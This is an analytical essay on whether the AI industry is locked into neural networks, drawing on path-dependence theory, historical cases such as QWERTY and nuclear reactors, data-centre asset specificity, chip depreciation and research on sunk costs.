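In the example above, neither winner is clearly worse, because each is the favourite of half the adopters. Arthur also gave an example with an inferior winner. Everyone gets 10 points from A at first, plus 1 more for every ten earlier adopters of A. B starts at 4 points but gains 3 for every ten earlier adopters of B. The first adopters choose A, which makes A more attractive to later ones, so nobody ever chooses B. A hundred adopters receive 1,450 points in total from A, but would have received 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

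Arthur assumed that adopters can't wait, that their payoffs depend only on who came before them, and that nobody owns or prices either technology. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that the two technologies can also share the market if the gains from adoption level off.

### The keyboard and the three degrees

The economic historian Paul David gave the theory its best-known example in a 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard. QWERTY's designer arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. In David's account, QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and students learned the keyboard that offices had. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, never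 gained more than a small market share, although David repeated a claim that typists who switched to it would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the experiments behind claims of Dvorak's superiority were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most, too little to justify retraining anyone. Puffert points out that they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Both sides could be right if QWERTY won by accident but its win did little harm.

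They developed their criticism in a 1995 article. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better.
- Second degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third degree: somebody knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative was better, and people still didn't adopt it.

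Only third-degree path dependence is an error that anyone could have corrected. To prove that a case is third-degree, a critic has to identify an alternative whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of getting everyone to switch together. Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing case.

They also argue that such errors are unlikely to last, because anyone who knows of a better technology can profit by promoting it. In Arthur's second example, an owner of B could pay the first ten adopters just over 6 points each to choose it and the next ten just over 3, for a total of a little more than 90 points. B would then match A, and by the 31st adopter it would be ahead. The owner could then charge the remaining 70 adopters up to 840 points in total without leaving them worse off than with A.

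Something similar happened in home video. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977. VHS could record for longer, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

Puffert answers that David and Arthur were mainly concerned with cases in which nobody could foresee the payoffs. An owner who doesn't know that B will improve so quickly has no reason to subsidise it, and the market may settle on A before anyone finds out. This argument fits a new field of research better than video recorders, which buyers could compare in a shop.

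Some claims of lock-in concern technologies that nobody has developed. People have argued, for instance, that electric cars would have become better than petrol cars if manufacturers had built them since 1900, because batteries would have improved so much. Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims "hypothetical path dependence" and say nobody can prove or refute them, since they depend on what people would have learned from research they never did. Later events can provide some evidence, though. Battery research for phones and laptops eventually helped make electric cars competitive, but that doesn't mean they would have been the better choice in 1900.

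### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is the closest precedent with large capital costs. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) examines how light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow neutrons, came to dominate the market despite a reputation as inferior to other designs. Cowan attributes their success largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted compact reactors for submarines.

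The US government then wanted a civilian plant quickly. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, the fastest way was for Admiral Hyman Rickover's navy team to adapt a reactor design meant for a warship. Their plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was operating less than four years after site work began. In the 1960s, American manufacturers sold light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, to win orders and gain experience. France had its own working gas-cooled design but switched to light water around 1970, when light water already had a large lead in orders and operating experience. This history matches Arthur's model, with the navy as the first adopter.

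Light-water reactors may also have prevailed partly on merit. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that some of the other options proved too difficult, less safe or uneconomic in demonstration programmes. But gas-cooled and liquid-metal-cooled reactors worked in demonstrations, so light-water reactors had real alternatives.

No rival to large neural networks has reached that stage. A utility in 1965 could compare light water with other reactors that were already producing electricity, but a developer in 2026 could compare its models only with an idea. A reactor also can't be converted to another design and may run for 40 years, whereas AI chips last a few years and can run many different methods. Testing a new kind of reactor takes years and a lot of money, while a researcher can try a new learning algorithm on a few GPUs, at least on a small scale.

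Another difference is that a government and its navy made the crucial early choices about reactors, while private firms are making most of those about AI. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded in *Path Dependence* that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies had no empirical support in private markets, but that less was known about other settings. Even if Cowan is right about reactors, the case doesn't show that private firms would make the same mistake.

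### Increasing returns in AI

Arthur's model applies to AI only if each new user makes the current approach more valuable to the next user. Software tools are probably the clearest example of this effect. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2007, and programmers have since written libraries that run common neural network operations very fast. Researchers who use those operations benefit from years of other people's work, but a researcher who needs an unusual operation has to write and tune the code, and may abandon a good idea because the code is slow. Large developers can afford to work without Nvidia's tools. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers. Both still train large neural networks, so changing chip suppliers is easier than changing the research paradigm.

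Engineers' skills also grow with use. People who have trained a large model know how to keep thousands of chips busy and what to do when the model's error suddenly jumps. Some of this knowledge is unpublished, and new engineers learn it from colleagues. Much of the knowledge would carry over to any other method that needs a large cluster, but it would be of little use to a company whose programs ran on ordinary processors.

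Chip designers need a large market because developing an advanced chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Neural networks provide that market. In 2017, Nvidia began adding matrix-multiplication circuits to its GPUs, and it later added very low-precision arithmetic, which neural networks tolerate better than many scientific programs. These changes make neural networks cheaper to run, which attracts more users, whose spending pays for the next design.

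Developers can also get data from the use of their products. Conversations with chatbots show what people ask for, and coding tools record which suggestions programmers accept. Developers also pay for exercises with checkable answers to use in reinforcement learning. The same exercises could be used to train a system built on a different method, so the data gives an advantage more to the companies that hold it than to the method they use.

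Products that customers build on AI models probably lock in a research direction less than they appear to. Companies write instructions for a model, connect it to their own software and test the results. They often move work between OpenAI and Anthropic, which is easy because both companies' systems take requests in ordinary language and return text or carry out tasks. Customers don't need to know how the systems work, so a completely different kind of AI that could handle the same requests could use the same connections.

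Growth in adoption can also work against a popular technology by driving up the price of its inputs, as Arthur mentions in his 1983 version. High compute prices, like those of 2026, give researchers a reason to look for methods that need fewer chips. Nobody has measured whether this effect is stronger than the gains from better tools and skills, so Arthur's formula can't be used to calculate how large a lead would lock the field in.

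### The hardware lottery

Several years before her essay against scaling, Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had worked out backpropagation, the procedure networks use to learn from their errors, and had applied it to convolutional networks, which suit images. But the processors they had to use did most calculations one after another, while a neural network needs many at once. GPUs can do this, but chip makers developed them for video games, and researchers only later adapted them to neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group trained a network of similar size on three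 machines with GPUs.

Gamers therefore paid to develop a technology for their own purposes that AI later used, much as the navy did for nuclear power. The history supports Hooker's worry that good ideas can go without suitable machines for decades. It also shows that a field can change approach quickly, as computer vision did after AlexNet used only two gaming GPUs to beat methods that researchers had spent years refining.

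It would be harder to show that an idea works if it needs a new chip. Hooker discusses capsule networks, which are meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together, as a possible recent example. They use operations that don't reduce neatly to large matrix multiplications, so they ran slowly on existing chips. They might have succeeded on other hardware, or they might just have been a worse idea, and we can't know which until somebody builds that hardware.

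### DeepMind's first-mover argument

Google DeepMind has argued that the current AI paradigm will be hard to displace. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Shah and colleagues needed to predict what kind of AI they would have to make safe, and they assumed that the current paradigm would remain dominant. They write that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaced it.

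One argument against expecting a paradigm shift in AI has three parts. The first is that the current paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital. Developers have built infrastructure that a new paradigm couldn't use as efficiently, and commitments on this scale are costly to change. Employers have also created demand for skills in the current paradigm, and Coursera's AI courses had 6.8 million enrolments in 2023. The second is that continued progress reduces the incentive to invest in alternatives, which are riskier, take longer to pay off and could strand existing equipment. The third is that no alternative looks nearly as promising.

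The evidence on capital is stronger than the evidence on skills. Course enrolments show that many people are learning about AI, but much of what they learn, such as statistics and programming, would be useful under another paradigm. Shah and colleagues also note, against their own second claim, that a cheaper alternative becomes more attractive as frontier AI gets more expensive. They cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or about 1,100-fold over the eight years. They still expect most research money to stay with the current paradigm.

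Their definition of the paradigm covers almost any system that uses large amounts of computation and data for learning and search. The two alternatives they name are "mind uploading", the copying of a human brain into software, and systems that make little use of learning. A new learning method that needed entirely different chips could count as a continuation of the current paradigm, even though it would make much of the existing hardware less useful. Their prediction could therefore come true even if the owners of today's chips lost a great deal of money.

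The first-mover advantage also differs from the problem that kept typists on QWERTY, which was that no typist could change the keyboards in every office. Google designs chips, writes the software for them, trains models and sells products, so it could change all of these together if it knew of something better. For a company like that, the main obstacles are the cost of the change and doubt about whether the alternative would work.

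In *The world needs to hedge its AI bets*, Joshi (2025) sees the same concentration of money as a danger, warning that trillions of dollars of spending could tie the world economy to large language models while research on other approaches slows. But his historical examples, the American railways of the nineteenth century and the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, are mostly about overbuilding, which can lose investors money without locking anyone else into the wrong technology.

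### Which degree the evidence supports

The evidence for first-degree path dependence is strong. Graphics chips made some research ideas much cheaper to try than others, and people have since built tools, careers and data centres around the ideas that worked. This is compatible with neural networks being the best choice all along.

Researchers can establish second-degree path dependence only in hindsight, because it requires a rival that turned out to be better. They could easily miss such a rival now. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older type of network grew with scale. A new approach whose advantage also grew with scale might look unimpressive in a small test, just as B looks worse than A to the first adopter in Arthur's second example. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several sizes and extrapolating, but they may still misjudge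 how it would perform at the frontier.

Nobody has demonstrated third-degree path dependence, which would require an alternative that people already had good reason to think was better. Shah and colleagues know of no serious candidate. Lock-in could explain why, since an approach that gets little money is unlikely to mature. But one would also expect no candidates if the current paradigm were better, so their absence doesn't prove an error.

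The concept of third-degree path dependence helps in deciding whether the industry has made a correctable mistake, but it matters much less for predicting how hard a change would be. Even if neural networks were the right choice in 2012 and still are today, a developer that had to abandon them in 2030 would need new tools, new skills and perhaps new chips.

The argument that somebody will profit from correcting a mistake is weakest when most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. Suppose another kind of AI improved more slowly but was much easier to control. The public would be safer, but investors couldn't charge the public for that safety, so they might not fund this kind of AI even if they knew it was better for society. Environmental harm raises a similar problem. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes path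 dependence among the mechanisms that could worsen AI's environmental effects. A government could pay for the alternative, but to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, it would still need evidence that the alternative worked and that the benefits exceeded the full cost of the change.

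## Whether the hardware ties developers to one method

If a developer had to abandon neural networks in 2030, it or its cloud provider would still have the sites and chips bought for them. How much value the sites and chips kept would depend on their asset specificity, which is how much value an asset loses when it moves from its intended use to the next best one. A mould for one model of car door has high specificity, while a delivery van has low specificity because many firms could use it.

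The economist Oliver Williamson used the idea to explain why firms make some things themselves and buy others. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), argues that simple market contracts usually work well for generic assets. But once a supplier has invested in specific assets, it and its buyer depend on each other. No contract can cover everything that might go wrong, so a large surprise can lead to a costly dispute. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) gives the example of Fisher Body, which in 1919 greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher couldn't have moved that capacity to other car makers immediately or without cost.

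Fisher's factory was specific to a customer, but a change of research direction is affected by whether an asset is specific to a method. An asset can have either kind of specificity without the other.

American companies in bankruptcy had to publish estimates of what their assets would fetch in a liquidation, and Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* used these estimates to measure specificity. In the average industry, fixed assets such as buildings and machines would have fetched 35% of their book value (the purchase price minus depreciation so far). The figure was over 60% in transport services and under 10% in personal services. Estimates were lower for assets that were hard to move, customised or quick to depreciate, and these three attributes explained nearly 40% of the differences between industries.

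### Other uses for each asset

A data centre's grid connection can't be moved, while its chips are easy to ship but age fast. The table ranks the parts of a data centre from least to most specific to one method.

| Asset | After a change of method | After a change of paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Fully usable | Usable for almost anything that needs electricity |
| Buildings and cooling | Fully usable | Usable for most computers, sometimes after a rebuild |
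| General GPUs | Usable if the method is mostly matrix multiplication | Usable for simulations and some other parallel work |
| Google's and Amazon's own chips | Usable for most neural networks | Little use |
| Chips built for one architecture | Usable only if the architecture stays | No use |

Land and grid connections would lose value mainly if the new paradigm needed little electricity and the site was too remote to attract another user.

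Data-center buildings are hard to adapt to different hardware. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that older halls supply about 20 kilowatts to each rack, or cabinet of servers. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws 120–140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so it can't go into an older hall without a rebuild. Putting lower-power racks into a new hall is easier but wastes capacity. A new hall with 1,000 racks at 130 kilowatts each can use 130 megawatts. If its owner filled it with 20-kilowatt racks of ordinary processors, they would use only 20 megawatts, about 15% of the power the owner had paid to connect.

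GPUs would suit many new kinds of neural network, but they would be a poor fit for a system that searches for short programs, because each step of such a search depends on the last and different searches branch in different ways.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips contain large grids of circuits for multiplying matrices and handle irregular calculations less well. They can still remain useful when the architecture changes. Google began using TPUs in 2015, two years before its researchers introduced the transformer, and the first ones ran older types of network. The chips' bigger weakness is that fewer customers have software for them, which is why the KBRA analyst expects them to be harder to re-lease than GPUs. TPUs therefore limit who can use them more than which methods they can run. Google has reduced that problem by offering TPUs to other developers, such as Anthropic.

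In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that can run only transformers. Leaving out the circuits for everything else makes room for more of the circuits that do the arithmetic transformers need. But the chip would be useless if developers gave up transformers, and Etched's chief executive acknowledged that the company would then fail. The large cloud companies have mostly bought GPUs or designed more general chips of their own, so little of today's spending depends that heavily on one architecture.

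If a new paradigm needed different chips but the same amount of power, the owner of a $45 billion campus would have to find another use for about $27 billion of chips, but would keep most of the value of the other $18 billion.

### New techniques on existing chips

There is a good argument that this hardware doesn't hold back new methods. Even with a budget the size of a country's, developers need one or two years to get new compute working, but they can copy a new technique in months. A technique that gets better results from a little compute will usually achieve even more with a lot. The developers with the most compute therefore gain the most from a new idea, whoever thought of it, and have a strong reason to adopt it.

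The shift to reasoning models suggests that hardware does not tie developers to one method. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its method. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, a program scored them, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models in February. Five developers had released such models in under six months, which is less time than it takes to build a large data centre.

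Developers then put much more compute into reasoning training. DeepSeek estimated that R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, excluding the cost of the model it started from. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much training compute for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1. But having the most chips didn't guarantee success. DeepSeek had far fewer than Meta, which didn't release a leading reasoning model that year.

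The new technique didn't make any of the developers' hardware useless, because chips they had packed close together for pretraining could also generate the answers that this training needs.

The second episode began on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors had noticed DeepSeek's claim that it had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, for $5.6 million. DeepSeek got that figure by multiplying the final training run's 2.8 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It left out staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Still, the run was cheap for a model of that quality, and many investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips.

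The companies building data centres increased their spending, contrary to those investors' fears. Eight days later, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion in 2025, and in July it raised the figure to $85 billion. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that AI capital spending grew from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026, and the latest company forecasts are higher.

This could mean that a more efficient method made each chip more valuable, or that the companies had already committed too much to stop. Existing commitments can explain why a company carried out its old plan, but not why it adopted a larger one. But fear of falling behind rivals might explain the increase, so the episode doesn't prove that efficiency raised the value of chips.

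DeepSeek's savings also came from techniques that suit GPUs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips process faster than longer ones. Other developers could use both techniques on the GPUs they already had. DeepSeek itself wanted more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was American restrictions on chip exports, not a lack of money.

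Researchers are also trying to replace parts of the transformer. A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. State space models such as Mamba, introduced in 2023, instead carry forward a summary of fixed size, so their computation grows in proportion to the length. The summary can lose details, so many developers combine the two designs. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H models, announced in 2025, only about 8% of the layers use attention.

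The first version of Mamba made poor use of the matrix-multiplication circuits in GPUs. In 2024 its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, rewrote the calculation as matrix multiplications, which made the core step two to eight times faster. The version that suited existing chips did best, a small case of Hooker's hardware lottery.

Most language models produce one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. A diffusion language model instead starts with noise or blanks, fills in many positions at once and revises them over several passes. If it writes 200 tokens in 20 passes, the chip reads the parameters 20 times instead of 200, although each pass takes more arithmetic. This suits GPUs, whose arithmetic circuits often sit idle waiting for data from memory. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because a conventional model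 can then use each reading of the parameters for all of them. Google demonstrated an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and the start-up Inception sells diffusion models under the name Mercury.

As far as outsiders can tell, neither approach has replaced the transformer in the leading models, so this work is weaker evidence of fast switching than the spread of reasoning models is. But Nvidia and Google, which have both invested heavily in current hardware, are developing alternatives to the standard transformer that run well on chips they already make.

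### A method with little use for compute

All of these methods can use large amounts of compute, so adopting them maintains or increases the value of a developer's data centres. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a method that reduced that value.

The argument from copying also assumes that a technique that does well with a little compute will do even better with a lot. This has usually been true of neural networks, but it needn't be true of every technique. Suppose a new method has half the reducible error of the current one at a small amount of compute, but its error falls with half the exponent as compute grows. In the table, the current method follows the corrected Chinchilla curve.

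| Compute | Error, current method | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The two methods work equally well at about 2,400 units of compute. The new method works better for a university with 100 units. The current one works better for a developer with 100,000, so the developer's refusal to switch wouldn't be evidence of lock-in. But many customers might be satisfied with an error of 0.33 at a thousandth of the compute, and a field that had never built such large data centres might have put most of its effort into the new method.

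Settling this question would require a publicly known method that matched the best current systems on work customers pay for but gained little from large clusters. If the developers with the most chips adopted it about as quickly as they adopted reasoning models, and ordered fewer chips as a result, their hardware would not be tying them strongly to one method. Lock-in would look much more likely if only developers with few chips adopted it.

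Developers with many chips might also be slow to adopt a new method because their researchers are used to other methods. A study could test this by comparing developers that own their chips or hold long leases with similar developers that rent at short notice. If only the developers with owned chips or long leases were slow to adopt the method, contracts and hardware would explain the delay better than habit.

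An easier test would be a method that needed plenty of compute but ran badly on GPUs. Such a method could lower the value of the chips but not the demand for power and buildings. Google designs its own chips and could make one for the new method, while a firm that depended on Nvidia would have to wait. There is no clear example of either kind of method yet.

### How long the chips stay useful

Chips can tie their owner to a method only while they are worth keeping. The chips in the $45 billion campus cost $27 billion. If the owner depreciates them evenly over three years, their book value falls by $9 billion a year and reaches $0 at the end of the third year. Over six years, it falls by $4.5 billion a year and is still $13.5 billion after three years.

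A short chip life makes it easier to change hardware, because the owner soon has to buy new chips anyway and can choose a different kind. But it makes time on the current chips more expensive. A developer that gave the whole campus to an unproven method for a year would use up $9 billion of chips if they last three years and $4.5 billion if they last six. With a six-year life, though, a developer that replaced the chips after three years might have to write off as much as $13.5 billion.

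Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes book value from value in use (what the chips will earn for their owner), exit value (what a buyer would pay) and replacement value (what the same computing capacity would cost today). If buyers get 49% more computing for their money each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same capacity would cost about $8.2 billion after three years. Under the six-year life, selling the chips at 35% of book value, the average Kermani and Ma found, would bring in $4.7 billion. Neither figure is a forecast, but both are well below the book value of $13.5 billion.

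Cloud companies mostly depreciate their chips over five or six years, but they interpret the evidence differently. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumption to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion, as Behind the Balance Sheet reports. According to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, the change added $2.6 billion to Meta's 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion.

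The investor Michael Burry thinks such assumptions are too generous and estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, defends Kshirsagar's estimate of one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect who said that heavily used GPUs last one or two years, or three at most. It also argues that chips become obsolete before they fail, because producing a token on a three-year-old H100 costs about five times as much as on a GB200.

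Oracle's experience counts against the claim about physical failure. On its September 2026 earnings call, the company said it had renewed or resold expiring GPU contracts at 20% higher prices, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old. It also reported a GPU utilisation rate of 97.9% (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). CoreWeave, a cloud provider specialising in AI, has a contract for Nvidia's A100 chips that runs into 2029, nine years after the model came out. The individual chips may be younger than that, because Nvidia sold A100s for several years.

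Oracle and CoreWeave both profit if people believe old chips stay valuable. CoreWeave's finance chief also said only a very limited share of its fleet was coming up for renewal. Rajgopal adds that a chip can still work even if its owner chose the wrong depreciation period or earned a poor return. Some old chips also stay in service because their halls can't take new ones. The owner of a hall with 20 kilowatts per rack may do better renting out A100s at a low price than leaving it empty.

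The shortage of compute probably explains much of the rest. A one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and about $2.80 in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. The price rose by 65% even though the chips were older. While better chips are scarce, a chip that costs five times as much to run per token can still be profitable. If supply caught up, it could become unprofitable within months.

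Frontier developers also tend to want new chips long before the old ones fail. ServerNews, in a Russian-language summary of CNBC's reporting, says that in March 2026 OpenAI had dropped plans to expand at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, because it wanted newer Nvidia chips elsewhere. Oracle called the reports false, though its reply covered only existing projects. It later said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. According to ServerNews, Microsoft's exit from its contract with Oracle also involved outdated Nvidia hardware. A frontier developer may need a chip for only two or three years, but the chip's owner needs to rent it out for longer.

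If the research paradigm changed, the owner might find nobody who wants the chips, and the lower estimates of chip life would be closer to the truth, regardless of the hardware's condition.

How long chips last also affects who could try other methods after a crash. When telecoms companies failed in the early 2000s, other firms bought their fibre-optic cables cheaply and could use them for decades. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that AI chips would leave nothing comparable, because newcomers with three-year-old chips couldn't compete with companies that had current ones. But universities wouldn't need to compete on price, so if old GPUs kept working for six or more years, a glut could let researchers test many ideas that run on GPUs but are too expensive to test now.

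How quickly a developer can change its hardware may depend more on how fast its fleet grows than on how long each chip lasts. Epoch AI found that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a developer grew at that rate and bought only a new kind of chip, the new chips would provide 62% of its compute after one year and 85% after two, even if it retired none of the old ones. If it instead kept its capacity constant and replaced each chip after six years, those shares would be only 17% and 33%. Changing the hardware would therefore take much longer if investors lost confidence in the current method and stopped paying for growth.

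## How sunk costs and fixed payments bear on later decisions

A developer may need years to replace its hardware, and until then it has to decide what to do with the chips and contracts it already has. The textbook rule is to ignore money that can't be recovered and compare only future costs and benefits. Suppose a developer has spent $900 million on a training method, needs another $100 million to finish, and expects the result to be worth $60 million. It should stop, because finishing would lose it another $40 million. This would be true whether it had already spent $5 million or $5 billion.

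The rule also covers some money a company hasn't paid yet. Anthropic will owe Amazon its minimum spend whatever research it does, so it should ignore that sum when it chooses between research methods. In its contracts with SpaceX, it should ignore only the payments for the initial and notice periods, because it can still avoid later payments.

Executives may mistakenly stay with a method because they have already spent so much on it. But fixed payments can affect research even if executives ignore sunk costs entirely. Compute that a company has to pay for anyway can change which method is cheapest, and debt can change which projects the owners are willing to fund.

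### What the experiments found

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play an executive at a company with falling income. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get extra development money. Others read that someone else had made the choice. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave much more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

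Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and one explanation is that people want to justify their first decision. However, the students didn't know what either division would earn from the new money, so giving more to the weaker one wasn't clearly a mistake. It might have needed the money more.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested the sunk cost effect by selling season tickets to the first 60 people who asked for one at Ohio University's theatre, charging each a randomly chosen price of $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

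This famous result is fairly weak. The $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one, which is odd if people respond to how much they have spent. The early differences are also statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected.

The effects were larger in their questionnaires. In one, people imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using $1 million to develop such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed. In a further test, people put the chance of financial success at 41% for the partly built plane and 34% for the one not yet started.

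The first group's last payment would complete a $10 million plane, while the second group's would buy a $1 million one. Arkes and Blumer tried to fix this mismatch by raising the cost of the new plane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed, but they would have had to pay the whole $10 million themselves. Neither version offered a new project on the first group's terms, so some people may have been responding to how little was left to pay. Finishing was still a poor idea because a better plane was already on sale.

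In another questionnaire, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had paid for both a $100 ski trip and a $50 one they expected to enjoy more, and could go on only one. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when other students were told that they had won a free trip and could choose either, 44 out of 86 also chose the $100 one. Those students had spent nothing, so many people in both groups may have treated the price as a sign of quality.

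In the questionnaire most like a decision about chips, people chose whether a printing company should buy a bankrupt rival's press for $10,000. The press was 50% faster than the company's own and cost about half as much to run. Of the 64 people told that the company had recently spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 would have bought the press, compared with 43 of the 81 told that it had spent the money on a new press of its own. A company that has just bought chips might be similarly reluctant to buy better ones, although an owner who had just doubled the company's printing speed might reasonably see less need for another press.

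Studying sunk costs made little difference to how students answered Arkes and Blumer's ski question. Of 61 students in an economics class who had studied sunk costs that semester, 20 chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

Later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave Staw's scenario to 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had, and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists a 2022 replication with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

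Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed the usual sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse effect when they made actual decisions. People's answers about an imaginary company may therefore be a poor guide to how they would run a real one.

### When past spending should count

Some people who appear to commit the sunk-cost fallacy are behaving sensibly. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives three kinds of reason to consider past spending: it can provide information, affect a reputation, or leave too little money or time for anything else.

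Past spending can show how likely a project is to succeed, which can be a reason to stop as well as to continue. When psychologists gave petroleum geologists a drilling scenario, the geologists became less willing to pay for another well as the number of dry wells rose, and they thought the next one less likely to produce oil. Similarly, a developer whose new architecture has failed at five model sizes has reason to think it less likely to work at the next.

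*Mnemonomics* (2011) explains the sunk-cost effect as a response to limited memory. Someone who has forgotten why they started a project can infer from a large investment that they once had good reasons. A company whose original project team has left may be in the same position, though written records of those reasons would be a better guide than the amount spent.

Abandoning projects can harm a company's reputation. A developer that walked away from several half-built sites might have to pay landlords more in advance for the next one, so finishing a mildly unprofitable site could be worthwhile.

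Lack of money is perhaps the most relevant reason for developers to continue with a method after finding a better one. Suppose a developer starts with 100, can't borrow, and spends 80 on method A. Finishing A would cost another 20 and bring in 50, a gain of 30. The developer then discovers method B, which would cost 60 and bring in 120, a gain of 60. It would prefer B but has only 20 left, so it finishes A, whereas a richer company would switch to B.

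The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged the textbook rule. In *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, Steele (1996) defended the rule as a consequence of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. The exceptions above are also consistent with the rule, because each depends on something in the future, such as the chance of success, how landlords will behave or what the company can still afford. But they make the fallacy hard to detect. An outsider who sees a developer persist with a disappointing method usually can't tell whether its executives are protecting their pride or know something the outsider doesn't.

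### From individuals to companies

A company's budgets, board and rivals might correct one executive's mistake, but this is hard to test because companies usually pay more for things they expect more from.

Guenzel's *In Too Deep* avoids this problem by studying American acquisitions in which the buyer agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose a company agrees to pay a million shares worth $100 each, and a general rise in the stock market lifts them to $108 before the deal closes. The acquisition now costs $8 million more, although nobody has learned anything new about the business. The paper compares deals from the same year for which the market moved differently between signing and closing.

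Buyers whose costs had risen by chance were less likely to later sell the business they had bought. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the market changes that affected these costs, a difference of 8.5 percentage points, reduced the rate of sale by 8–9%. Market changes after the deal closed, which couldn't affect the price, had no such effect. The effect shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who had made the deal left, and it was weaker in companies that were short of money.

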